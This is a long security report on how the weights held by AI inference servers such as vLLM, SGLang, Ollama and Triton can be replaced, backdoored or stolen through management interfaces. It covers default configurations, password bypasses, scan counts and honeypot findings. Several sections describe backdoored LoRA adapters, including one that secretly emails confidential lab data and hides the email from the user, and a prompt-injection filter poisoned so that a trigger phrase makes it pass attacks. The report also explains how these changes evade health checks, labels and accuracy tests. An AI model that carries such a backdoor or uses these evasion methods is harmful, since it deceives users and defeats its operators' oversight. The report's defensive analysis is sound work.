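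1. **Initialize.** The training program and the inference server open a channel between them. This happens once, before training begins. If they use separate GPUs, the channel is normally a communication group that all the GPUs involved join.
2. **Start.** The server prepares its model to receive weights.
3. **Update.** The weights arrive, either all together or in several batches. The network request carries only a description of them, such as their names and dimensions.
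4. **Finish.** The server does any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to a lower precision, and can record a new version label.

The start, update and finish sequence repeats after every training step or every few steps. It can replace a server's weights completely. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a server starts with dummy weights, which produce nonsense. A training program then sends it the real weights, and the same server produces normal text.

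The server usually pauses while the weights change. The operator can cancel the requests in progress, wait for them to finish, or freeze them and resume them afterwards. If the operator freezes them, an answer can begin under the old weights and end under the new ones, and the user's program detects only a delay.

Hao and colleagues report a large test in which the training program and the inference servers each ran on 16 eight-GPU machines. The system stayed stable for more than 100 training steps. Weights on a cluster like that change so often that one more update would not look unusual. The operator could not check today's weights against a fingerprint of yesterday's, and would have to compare the server's weights with what the training program sent.

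To misuse these functions when the GPUs are separate, an attacker needs to be able to send an HTTP request, run a program that can join the communication group, and supply weights that fit the model's structure. A firewall between the server and the attacker's machine could therefore block the transfer even if the request got through. But the attacker may not have to send a whole model, because one of vLLM's transfer methods sends only changes to selected weights.

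### Whether updates need development mode

vLLM's guides disagree about when the update functions are available over HTTP. The weight-transfer guide requires development mode, while the vLLM security guide requires only that the server generates text and leaves the functions off its list of those that need development mode.

In the vLLM 0.16.0 source file that defines these functions, the step that attaches them to the HTTP server stops immediately if development mode is off. This check covers the initialize and update functions as well as pausing and resuming. The vLLM 0.19.0 guide, Hao and colleagues, and the weight-transfer guide as it stood in November 2026 also state that development mode is required.

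The security guide is therefore probably wrong about the condition. It may describe a broader check elsewhere in the program, which tests whether the server generates text, and omit the narrower one.

The development mode requirement applies only to HTTP. The weight-transfer guide mentions no such requirement for updates through the gRPC control service, so an operator who checks only that development mode is off could overlook that route.

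### Why labels and health checks prove little

In both vLLM and SGLang, the caller supplies the version label, so an attacker who sends altered weights can label them with the version the operator expects to see.

If a weight update fails partway in vLLM, the model is left with some new weights and some old ones, but the server's health check still reports success. A monitoring system that relied only on that check would keep sending users to a broken model. vLLM refuses to finish the failed update, and the training program has to repeat it from the start before the model can safely generate text again.

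vLLM's health check tests whether the program is running and does not compare the weights with anything, so it can report a half-loaded model as healthy and will do the same for a complete but unauthorised one. One of vLLM's transfer methods, ModelExpress, installs published versions that nobody can change afterwards. Its records should be a better basis for an audit than a free-text label, unless the attacker can also publish versions.

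### SGLang's update from disk

SGLang has three ways to update a running model. In two of them, which resemble vLLM's, the training program either passes weights to a server on the same GPUs or sends them over a communication group. In the third, the caller gives SGLang the location of a saved model, and SGLang loads the weights from there.

An attacker using this function does not need to join a GPU channel, but must be able to call the function, and the altered weights must be somewhere the server can read. A shared volume could be that location, since anyone who can write to it could add a folder without changing the original model. A restart should bring back the original, because the server would load the model named at launch.

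An update from disk also leaves better evidence, because the altered files may still be there for an investigator to examine. Weights sent from GPU to GPU need never exist as a file on the server's disk. SGLang's developers call the disk method the safest for keeping a service available, because the saved model is "the source of truth" from which new servers can load and failed ones can recover. But if an attacker has altered the saved model, every server that loads it will get the altered weights.

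Users may notice the update itself. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* says that the related SGLang-Omni server rejects a weight update while requests are active, unless the caller cancels them or has already paused the server in a particular way. An intruder on a busy server would therefore have to interrupt users' requests, so a burst of cancelled requests would be worth investigating.

SGLang's engine for image-generating models restores the original weights if any part of an update fails to load, while vLLM leaves the model half-updated until someone sends a full set of weights again.

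### When the attacker only replaces a file

An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-8597 without contacting the server. The flaw was in Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK, a library customers use to deploy models on Amazon's cloud, not in NVIDIA's Triton. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) explains that the library's component for Triton loaded stored model files without checking whether anyone had altered them. A person who could write to the storage location could replace a file with a malicious pickle, and the inference container would run the pickle's code when loading it.

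Closing every management port would not have stopped this attack, because the server was loading the model the operator had chosen, as normal. Someone with the same storage access could also have supplied altered weights without any malicious code, and nothing in the loading step would have detected them.

OSV's *CVE-2026-8597* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.4, which is lower than the scores of most flaws in TorchServe, Triton and vLLM. The score is based on an attacker who already has considerable privileges. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but in many companies a good number of employees and automated programs can write to model storage.

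AWS disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-8596, in the same bulletin. The library checked the integrity of some models using a code computed from the file and a secret key. It stored the key in the container's environment variables, which Amazon's functions for describing a model returned in plain text. Anyone who could call those functions and write to the storage could replace a file and compute a valid code for it.

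AWS fixed both flaws in versions 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 of the library. Customers also have to rebuild models they made with an affected version, because the key may otherwise remain in the container's settings.

### The pharmaceutical backdoor

The malicious adapter that Red Hat tested comes from Kaplan's study, which the security company Origin published in June 2026. Kaplan wanted the smallest believable demonstration and chose Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a public model with half a billion weights. The adapter adds 8.8 million weights, and training it took about six minutes on a desktop graphics card.

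Its training examples teach the model to act as an assistant in a drug-research laboratory, with tools for sending email and saving notes. According to Red Hat, 130 of the 270 examples contain confidential research data. In these, the model writes itself a private note about forwarding the data, emails the data to an outside address, and then answers the user's question without mentioning the email. The other 140 show normal behaviour, including ordinary emails to colleagues. Without these normal examples, the model might email data outside the company so often that somebody would soon notice.

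Kaplan reports "about 200" examples, half of them ordinary. Red Hat's figure is more reliable because Red Hat breaks it down by type.

The backdoor is triggered by a topic rather than a password. Compound codes, measurements and the word "confidential" can all activate it, so the researcher triggers it during ordinary work. The private note appears in a block of text that a chat program may hide from the user.

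Red Hat ran four prompts through vLLM, with and without the adapter. The base model behaved normally on all four. With the adapter, the model tried to send data out on both prompts that contained confidential research and behaved normally on the other two. The email tool was a stand-in that only wrote to a file.

Four prompts are enough to show that the backdoor exists, but too few to show how often it works. Neither Red Hat nor Kaplan gives a success rate, and Kaplan warns people who try the model that results may vary because it is deliberately weak. Both companies also sell products they present as a defence. The demonstration is easy to check because Kaplan published the training code and the finished model.

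Operators often store weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. Origin's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-BD* notes that one 8-bit method destroyed the published model's backdoor, while the 4-bit versions kept it. An operator who tests a copy made with that 8-bit method but serves the full-precision model could therefore miss the backdoor.

### How little data a backdoor needs

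Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured what the pharmaceutical demonstration left out. The experiments used a filter that labels prompts as either harmless or attempts to hijack an AI application. Lelle added poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a hijacking attempt, labeled "benign", that began with a citation of an internet standard, RFC 8472.

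Ten poisoned examples had no measurable effect. With 15, the citation got an average of 31% of hijacking attempts past the filter. With 20 it was 73%, and with 25 it was 100% in the first run. In that run, the filter's accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7%, the same as an unpoisoned filter's.

These figures are for a model with 1.5 billion weights. A related model with 7 billion needed fewer poisoned examples. Five gave a success rate of 58%, and 15 made the attack work almost every time. The attack was less dependable on a small Llama model. With three adapters trained on 25 poisoned examples, it succeeded in about 90% of attempts or more on two, but in only 30% on the third. A longer trigger made of common words had an average success rate of 79%.

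Kaplan cites other studies with similar findings. In one, malicious adapters responded to their triggers nearly every time and still performed well on normal tasks. In another, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using only about 250 poisoned documents.

Such small numbers matter most when the attacker can only insert examples into somebody else's training data. An attacker who can load an adapter or replace a file chooses all the training data and can use as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs. Keeping the model's normal behaviour intact is harder, though Lelle's accuracy results suggest that it isn't very hard.

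A backdoor can also spread through useful adapters. *LoRATK* reports that an attacker can train a malicious adapter once and then merge it with several legitimate ones, without further training. The merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful skill, so people have a reason to download them.

### How well tests find one

Lelle built a test that adds many different phrases to the start of hijacking attempts and records how often each phrase makes the filter call the attempts harmless. One phrase with an unusually large effect suggests a narrow backdoor, and a high average effect across phrases suggests a broad one. Lelle calibrated the test on 34 adapters, and it separated the poisoned ones from the clean ones perfectly when the phrases included something close to the trigger. When they didn't, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

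It is hard to know which phrases count as close to the trigger. The model trained on one RFC citation responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time, but to similar citations from bodies such as ISO only 17% of the time. A defender who tried many official-looking references but no RFCs would probably see little response. When the trigger was made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely on phrases that did not resemble the trigger.

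A second test measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across parts of the model. It uses only the adapter's weights, so the defender doesn't need to guess a trigger. Like the first test, it separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model, but on the 7-billion-weight model it scored 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The right cut-off also depended on the adapter's size. The one chosen for medium adapters missed every poisoned small adapter and flagged every clean large one. An operator would need a set of trustworthy adapters of the same size, for the same base model, to interpret the result.

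*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, also examines the weights directly, because testing every adapter on a public site for unknown triggers would be impractical.

Red Hat is more pessimistic, writing that nobody can scan an adapter for a backdoor triggered by meaning. Lelle's results show that examining the weights can reveal a backdoor under favourable conditions, but both of Lelle's triggers were specific phrases, not topics like confidential drug research. Red Hat may be right about topics, but it did not run a scanner to check. Kaplan cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof is not specific to language models, and it is unclear how far it applies to them.

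### A crude swap and a narrow backdoor compared

Suppose a company handles 20,000 requests a day with a model that answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. One attacker replaces it with a cheaper model that answers 750 correctly. Another adds a backdoor that acts on one request in 10,000 and changes nothing else.

The accuracy test detects the swap immediately, because a drop of 15 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The test will almost certainly miss the backdoor. If the test questions resemble normal traffic, there is about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 contains the trigger. If one does, the score changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

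Comparing file hashes with a trusted record detects both a replaced model and a backdoored one, because changing even a single weight changes the hash. This works only if the attacker altered the stored files after the company made the record. If the attacker wrote the weights into the running server, the stored files still match and the check passes. Hashing the copy in GPU memory is harder, because servers often split, merge or convert the weights as they load them.

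Whether output monitoring detects the change depends on what the company looks for. The swap affects all 20,000 answers a day, so average length, error rates and complaints would probably shift. The backdoor acts only about twice a day, too rarely to shift any average noticeably. But if it sends an email to an unknown address, as in Kaplan's demonstration, a rule that flags new recipients could catch it the first time. That rule would miss a backdoor like Lelle's, because its only visible effect is the word "benign", which the filter produces routinely.

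The company's best option is to check the weight files against a trusted hash and then restart the server from them. Restarting removes both changes if the attackers made them only in memory. Neither step helps if the backdoor was already in the model when the company recorded the hash.

### Whether anyone has done this

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker replacing or backdooring the weights on somebody else's inference server. The pharmaceutical adapter and Lelle's filters are experiments, and AWS's bulletin on the SageMaker flaws mentions no attacks. Kaplan looked for public evidence that governments supply AI developers with ready-made backdoor adapters and found none.

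The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that these attacks haven't happened than it would be for attacks that victims notice, such as ransomware. Red Hat points out that loading an adapter into vLLM while it runs may leave only an ordinary successful request in the log, and the server returns to normal once the attacker unloads it. An operator who didn't keep those logs, or who never compared the list of loaded models with the approved list, would have little to investigate.

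## Why default deployments expose these interfaces

Many attacks on a management interface begin with a connection that the operator never meant to allow. These connections often succeed because people install inference servers from container images, guides and cloud templates whose settings accept requests from other machines. Developers also wrote much of this software for private networks and didn't require a password.

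### How TorchServe's default spread

In 2023, Oligo found that the configuration file in TorchServe's code repository opened the inference, management and metrics ports on every network interface, even though the documentation described the management interface as reachable only from the same machine. The installation guide and the official container image used the same settings. A container image packages a program with its configuration, so everyone who downloads it starts with these settings.

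The image's startup script made the mistake harder to notice because it displayed a hardcoded management address, 127.0.0.1, regardless of the real setting. An operator who checked the startup message would have concluded that outsiders could not reach the port.

Amazon's and Google's own container images with TorchServe had the same default. Oligo Security also lists KServe, Kubeflow and MLflow, three widely used projects for running machine-learning systems, among the software that inherited the problem. Someone who installed one of these might never have opened a TorchServe configuration file. Oligo says additional controls in Amazon's and Google's managed services reduced the exposure, but customers who ran the images themselves had to find and correct the setting.

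Amazon corrected its images on September 12, 2023, and Meta changed TorchServe's own default on October 2. Neither change affected containers that were already running, or companies' private copies of old images, until someone rebuilt them.

Image authors have a practical reason to choose 0.0.0.0. A container normally has its own private network, where 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server that listened only on that address couldn't answer anyone outside, including the person who started it. The operator then controls what outsiders can reach by publishing ports, which means having the host machine forward them into the container. By default, Docker, the most common container software, publishes a port on all of the host's network interfaces. TorchServe's standard instructions for starting the container published both the management port and the inference port, although most users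 needed only the inference port.

### Ollama beyond the local machine

The Ollama program has a safer default of listening on 127.0.0.1, according to Ollama's *FAQ*. But the official container image listens on 0.0.0.0 (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Ollama in the Wild*), and the usual instructions for running it publish the port.

Default settings can determine how serious a flaw is. Wiz's *Probllama* describes CVE-2024-37032, a 2024 flaw that let attackers run code on Ollama servers. The default Linux installation accepted connections only from programs on the same machine, which greatly reduced the risk of a remote attack. In the container, the server accepted outside connections and ran as root, so an attacker could overwrite system files and take control.

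Ollama's container image accepts connections from every network by default, but the ordinary installation does not. Cyera describes this as the default for Ollama in general. The error is understandable, since Cyera counts more than 100 million downloads of the image, but it could lead an investigator to look for the wrong cause. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* correctly states that operators very often set the listening address to 0.0.0.0, but that it isn't the default.

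Operators change the default local-only address because a colleague, a phone or a website hosted elsewhere can't reach a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. Ollama's FAQ explains how to do this with the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting, and its examples for macOS and Linux use 0.0.0.0. The entry on exposing Ollama to a network doesn't mention that the server has no password.

The same FAQ has a sample configuration for Nginx, a program often used as a proxy in front of other servers. The sample forwards every request to Ollama, so anyone who copies it unchanged exposes the functions for deleting, replacing and uploading models along with chat.

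There are also instructions for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, services that give a program on a private machine a public address. A server behind such a tunnel still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so checking the bind address would not reveal that the server is publicly reachable.

Cloud companies have made deployment even easier. Xu and colleagues mention a Google guide to running Ollama on rented GPUs, and ready-made packages from Amazon and DigitalOcean that combine Ollama with a chat website. A home router usually blocks unexpected connections from the internet, but a rented machine often has a public address. A 0.0.0.0 setting that can be fairly harmless at home can therefore be dangerous in a data centre, unless the customer has set up a firewall.

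Internet scans can't show which of the two causes is more common, because a server in a container looks the same from outside as one whose owner changed the address by hand.

### The trusted network

A wide bind address matters more when the server doesn't require credentials. Servers often don't, because their developers assumed that a private network would keep attackers out. According to vLLM's security guide, traffic between machines running a single model is insecure by default, and the operator must put those machines on an isolated network.

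vLLM inherits part of the problem from PyTorch Distributed, the component that lets programs on different machines work together. It has no authorization step, for performance reasons. It also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. One of its ports listens on every network interface by default, and vLLM can open that port even when the whole model runs on a single machine. An operator who restricts vLLM's HTTP address to 127.0.0.1 could still have this port open. PyTorch's developers regard the behaviour as intentional.

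Ray, which vLLM can use to distribute work, makes a similar assumption. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it. In a common multi-machine setup, vLLM also copies its main process's environment variables to all the other machines, except those on a short exclusion list. These may include Hugging Face access tokens and cloud storage keys. Even if an operator gives the keys only to the main machine to limit the damage from a break-in, vLLM copies them to every other machine unless the operator adds their names to the exclusion list.

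This design makes sense on a well-isolated cluster, where the machines exchange large amounts of data and checking each message would slow them down for little benefit. The assumption of isolation fails when somebody follows the same instructions on a rented machine with a public address, or when an attacker has already broken into another computer on the private network. The second case is the greater danger for a company with valuable models, since its inference servers are less likely to be directly on the internet.

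Oligo warns that an attacker may be able to reach even a server bound to 127.0.0.1 by making another program on the same machine, such as a web browser, send the request.

### Settings with misleading labels

Some operators look for security settings but miss important ones. Oligo found that TorchServe's documentation put the list of permitted download addresses, along with other settings that affected security, under performance tuning.

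vLLM's API key can mislead in a different way. An operator who sets a key might expect it to protect the whole server, but it covers only functions whose addresses begin in certain ways. One function that it leaves out, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, gives the same access to the model as the protected functions. The guide explains the gap at length and tells operators not to rely on the key alone. An operator who tested the key only on the usual chat function would see it working and might never read that page.

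Labels probably explain less of the exposure than container images do, because someone who runs a ready-made image may not read the documentation. Better labels would mainly help careful operators, who are also the most likely to be protecting something valuable. Exposures caused by poor labels may therefore do more harm than their number suggests.

### Research functions in ordinary releases

Researchers and businesses install the same vLLM and SGLang packages, so a function added for reinforcement learning can end up on a server that only handles customer requests.

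SGLang is the clearest case. The weight-sending functions behind CVE-2026-15978 came from training work but shipped in a normal release, so even a business that had never trained a model would have had them.

vLLM fits this explanation less well. To expose its HTTP functions for updating weights, an operator probably has to turn on development mode, against the developers' plain advice. No public count of such servers seems to exist, and Xu and colleagues caution against applying their Ollama figures to vLLM, because the two differ in their addresses, authentication and ways of being installed.

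### Who is responsible

Ollama's maintainers rejected Oligo's two findings about uploading and downloading models, arguing that operators should filter which functions users can reach. On this view, Ollama is meant to move models around. It listens only locally by default, and whoever changes that is responsible for securing it. A compulsory password would also inconvenience the many people who use Ollama only on their own computer.

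Researchers reply that developers should plan for what users predictably do. Opening Ollama's port for chat also exposes its management functions, so an attacker who can connect may be able to steal or change a model without finding a bug. Oligo compares an exposed Ollama server to an exposed Docker socket, the control channel through which a caller can start containers and often take over the host. Wiz calls the lack of authentication across AI tools of this kind a critical issue in its own right.

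Both sides have a good case, but the official installation method seems a fair test of whether an exposed interface is a vulnerability. A load function without a password is an ordinary feature if only programs on the same machine can call it. If the project's own image and instructions open that function to the network, the product has an unsafe default, even though each function works as intended. By this test, TorchServe's exposed management port in 2023 was a vulnerability. Ollama's container image has the same problem, but its ordinary installation does not.

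Whether an exposed interface is classed as a vulnerability or as a function working as designed affects whether operators hear about it. A recognised vulnerability gets a CVE number, scanning tools look for it, and the maintainers are under pressure to release a fixed version. None of this happens for a function that works as designed. Oligo calls such cases "shadow vulnerabilities", because an organisation that tracks its risks by CVE number won't find them.

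Vulnerability records for these interfaces are inconsistent. Oligo lists no CVE for TorchServe's exposed HTTP management port, yet the same mistake in the gRPC ports received CVE-2024-35199 a year later. Ollama's missing authentication had no CVE when Oligo published its dispute in 2024. It now has one, CVE-2025-63389, which *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites. Xu and colleagues report that China's national vulnerability database also has an entry for unauthorised access to Ollama.

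The pull function also has a CVE. Zenity Labs describes CVE-2026-5530, which covers Ollama contacting whatever address a caller gives as the source of a model. It affects versions up to 0.18.1, and Zenity Labs knew of no patch. The push function also accepts an address from the caller but has no equivalent CVE.

A CVE with no patch still helps operators learn that something is wrong. The only remedy is to change how the server is deployed, so installing updates won't clear the warning, and operators who are used to fixing CVEs that way may give up on it.

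Even when a patch exists, few exposed servers seem to get it. Ollama's developers wrote a fix for CVE-2024-37032 within about four hours of Wiz's report and released it three days later. A month after that, Wiz still found many vulnerable servers on the internet. Xu and colleagues tracked five Ollama flaws over a year and found that 0.43% to 2.90% of servers running a vulnerable version upgraded while keeping the same address.

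Those percentages probably understate how often people update. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, which left little time to observe an upgrade, and a server that changed its address and version at the same time would not be counted as upgraded. Still, exposed servers as a group became safer mainly because old ones disappeared and new ones started with newer software. A safer default in the next container image would reach those new servers even if nobody read a security notice.

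### How many servers are reachable

To find TorchServe servers in 2023, Oligo looked for a distinctive error message that the management interface returns to an empty request. A search on Censys, which catalogues internet-connected machines, found thousands. Oligo's own scan found tens of thousands of addresses, some belonging to governments and very large companies. Oligo does not explain the difference.

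The highest figure for Ollama is Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 exposed servers in May 2026. Neither Cyera's advisory nor its technical article, which GCVE reproduces, explains how Cyera arrived at the number.

Xu and colleagues describe their method in much more detail. Every day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, except for three days when collection failed, they tried Ollama's standard port on every address in IPv4, the older and still dominant internet addressing system. They counted only addresses that returned a valid Ollama response. They found 152,137 over the year, but only 16,059 answered on the last day.

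SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found a similar pattern among the 175,108 hosts it recorded over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

| Server | Source and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe | Oligo, 2023 | Censys search for an error message | Thousands |
| TorchServe | Oligo Security, 2023 | Its own scan | Tens of thousands of addresses |
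| Ollama | Wiz, June 2024 | Internet scan | More than 1,000 |
| Ollama | Oligo, October 2024 | Requests for the version number | About 10,000 |
| Ollama | SentinelLABS, published January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Ollama | Xu and colleagues, February 2026 | Daily scans for a year | 16,059 on the last day; 152,137 in total |
| Ollama | Cyera, May 2026 | Not given | About 300,000 |
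| Ollama | Elzer and colleagues, 2026 | Search on Shodan, a catalogue similar to Censys | Nearly 20,000 |

Cyera's figure is about 19 times the number of servers that responded to Xu and colleagues three months earlier. Growth is unlikely to explain the gap, since the Shodan search found nearly 20,000 servers. Cyera may have used a cumulative total or included other ports. The number of Ollama servers reachable on the standard port at any one time in 2026 was probably closer to 20,000 than to 300,000.

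Counting addresses over a long period overstates the number of exposed servers, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses and one computer can be counted several times. This may be why the two long studies seem to disagree about who runs the exposed servers. SentinelLABS found that 56% of hosts were on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to addresses that stayed online longer, and found that the five networks with the most exposure all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. The long-lived cloud servers are more worrying, because attackers have more time to find them and they usually have faster connections for copying out a model.

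The number of addresses answering each day rose by 53% over the year, although it fell for several months in the middle.

#### Reachable but not necessarily compromised

A scan shows only that a server answered a request, not that anyone has attacked it or that every function on it works. Oligo's error message revealed that a TorchServe management port was open, but not whether the operator had restricted where the server could load models from. Any count of exposed servers also includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

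*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested functions on a sample of 384. Requests sent without credentials got a response from the function that lists models in 75% of cases, from pull in 67%, from push in 54% and from the function that creates models in only 9%. These figures may be too low, because the harmless function that returns Ollama's version number reportedly responded in just 2% of cases, although Ollama normally answers such requests without credentials. A response from push does not prove that an upload would have succeeded.

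Exposure is still more serious for Ollama than for software in which an attacker must first find a flaw, because anyone who can connect to Ollama can copy a model if push works.

### What attackers have looked for

The best public evidence on attacks comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what visitors try to do. GreyNoise ran Ollama honeypots from October 2025 to January 2026 and captured 91,403 attack sessions, mostly from two campaigns.

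In one campaign, attackers misused the pull function by giving it the address of a machine they controlled instead of a model registry, then watched for the server to contact that machine. Contact proves that the server will make requests for a stranger. The activity came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas. Nearly all of it had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise thinks the attackers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though possibly ones willing to go further than they should.

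In the other campaign, two addresses generated 80,469 sessions in the 11 days from December 28, or 88% of the total. The requests named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and contained simple questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise believes that a professional attacker was looking for badly configured proxies that would give free access to paid models. Such an attacker wants to use a model at somebody else's expense and does not need a copy of it.

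Zenity Labs' honeypots also recorded tests of the pull function, receiving a few dozen requests from three addresses between March 24 and April 11, 2026. Zenity Labs is less inclined than GreyNoise to assume good intentions, because security companies had already flagged the addresses as malicious and one belonged to the anonymity network Tor. It still calls the activity reconnaissance, not exploitation.

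The same visitors also tried push, the function a weight thief would use. But their requests were identical to the ones for pull, with a random callback address where a model's name should be. According to the article that GCVE reproduces, Ollama first checks whether it has a model with the requested name. Their requests would therefore have uploaded nothing.

In the most recent experiment, Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys on cloud and university networks from June 29 to September 20, 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but some visitors tried to misuse the model-management functions, run commands and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Others tried to extract information or exhaust the server's resources.

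These reports show attackers interested in computing power, paid model access and ways into other systems. None records a successful theft of weights, and neither GreyNoise nor Zenity Labs describes a credible attempt.

Honeypots are a poor test for weight theft, however. The ones Elzer and colleagues built had no model behind them and advertised public models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which anyone can download. Real exposed servers also mostly offer public models. SentinelLABS found that the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the most common, so a thief who picked a server at random would usually gain nothing by copying its weights. Free use of the hardware is worth more to the thief, because the owner pays for the electricity.

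A few servers do hold models worth stealing. Wiz's 2024 scan found private models that were not in Ollama's public library. A thief could identify such a server from its list of models and then copy only the private one. A decoy server that advertised a convincing private model would be a better test of whether anyone is doing this.

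## Which protections work and how they have failed

Removing a management function protects the weights more reliably than putting a password on it. Passwords and network restrictions still help, but attackers and researchers have repeatedly found another way to reach the same function. Operators therefore also need to limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

### Listening only on the local machine

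A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, so an outsider can't directly call its functions to copy, replace or backdoor a model, even if the server has no password. However, any program on that machine can still connect, including the web browser.

Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, describes how a website could control Ollama through a visitor's browser. An attacker could exploit the flaw, CVE-2024-28224, using DNS rebinding. DNS translates domain names into network addresses. Browsers normally stop one website's scripts from reading another site's data, and they tell sites apart by domain name. In DNS rebinding, the attacker gets someone to open a page on the attacker's domain, then changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1, which is the visitor's own machine. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser lets the page communicate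 with Ollama on that machine. The switch could take as little as three seconds.

The page then had full use of Ollama's management interface. Doussot used it to read a text file on the victim's machine and upload it to an outside server. He left out the model's own files to save bandwidth, but he could have uploaded them the same way. Servers that ran an automated browser, for example to collect web pages, were also vulnerable.

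Ollama's developers wrote a fix on March 8, 2024, the day they received the report, and released it six days later in version 0.1.29. Doussot's company, NCC Group, had recommended checking the Host header, which contains the domain name the browser requested. In a rebinding attack, this is the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only local names rejects the request.

DNS rebinding worked again in 2026 against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running the AI agent OpenClaw. Researchers used it to reach Ollama and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, in NemoClaw, which suggests the problem was in how NemoClaw connected to Ollama.

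Trusting local requests can also fail as a protection when a proxy runs on the same machine. Jack (2026) reports in *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* that GPUStack, a program for running models across a group of GPUs, gave administrator rights to anyone who connected through such a proxy. GPUStack probably trusted requests from its own machine, and the proxy made outsiders' requests look local. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers have exploited. Version 2.2.2 fixes it, but operators also need to cancel any API keys that intruders created and replace their own cloud credentials.

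Putting a proxy in front of an inference server is standard advice, so the GPUStack flaw affected operators who had tried to follow it. A server should identify administrators by a credential, not by where their requests appear to come from.

### Passwords that cover only some routes

vLLM's API key protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. Its scoring and reranking functions each have one address with a protected prefix and another without. A caller with no key can't use the first address but can use the second. vLLM also leaves the functions that pause the model and cancel requests outside the protected prefixes, along with the weight-update functions.

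Triton can require one secret for inference and another for model control. But all administrators who use the same group of functions share one secret, so the operator can't revoke one person's access without changing the secret for everyone.

NVIDIA's example configuration restricts five groups of functions to administrators but leaves logging open to anyone who can connect. An earlier flaw in the logging function let callers write to files across the server. PyTriton applies the same token and list of restricted functions to both HTTP and gRPC, which avoids the common mistake of protecting the two differently.

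In 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws that let attackers get around Triton's authentication:

| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24206 | May 20 | Before 26.03 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-24207 | May 20 | Before 26.03 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-47481 | July 14 | Up to 26.04 | 6.5 |

NVIDIA has not published how any of the three flaws works. It classifies them all as authentication bypasses "using an alternate path or channel", meaning an attacker could reach a protected function by a route that lacked the authentication check.

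The release notes suggest that these were the routes for Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services for running models that each expect a server to accept requests in a particular form. When Triton detects that it is running on Google's service, it switches to that service's protocol for health checks and inference, according to Google Cloud's *Serving inferences with NVIDIA Triton*. Triton therefore offers some of the same functions at more than one address.

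Version 26.03 fixed the first two flaws and extended Triton's HTTP restrictions to the SageMaker and Vertex AI addresses, the latter according to NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.03*. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04* lists further work on the same addresses, but the third flaw affected that version too. The restrictions probably didn't cover these addresses originally, and the first repair was probably incomplete, but NVIDIA does not connect the changes to the flaws.

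If this explanation is right, many Triton servers were safe from the bypasses, because SageMaker support is off by default and Vertex AI support turns on automatically only in Google's prediction environment.

The severity scores are hard to compare. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24207 rates the potential damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as severe, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-24206* (2026) rates it as limited for all three. The third flaw also has a moderate score, but MITRE lists code execution among its possible effects, which would normally justify a higher score.

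How much a bypass helps an attacker depends on which functions the password protects. In Triton's "none" mode, a caller who got past the password should still have been unable to load a model, but in explicit mode the bypass could have let them replace a model or run code. The flaws mattered most to operators who had set a password, because servers without one had no check to bypass.

In May, CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24207 but judged that attackers could automate it. By June 28, ProjectDiscovery had published a scanner check for the flaw, *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server &lt;= 26.02* (2026), which both operators and attackers can use to find vulnerable servers.

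TorchServe's access keys are a better starting point because they are on by default. But without further security patches, operators themselves will have to block any way around the keys.

### Why second routes escape the check

Developers often attach a password check to an address instead of to the function behind it. If they later add another address for the same function, the new address is unprotected unless they remember to add the check. For example, vLLM's scoring function has two addresses in the same program, and only one requires a key.

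Developers have good commercial reasons to keep adding addresses to their servers, because cloud services have their own protocols and customers want a new server to work with software they already use. Version 26.04 of Triton, for example, added model management to an interface compatible with OpenAI's. Operators who use that interface have to secure another route to the load function.

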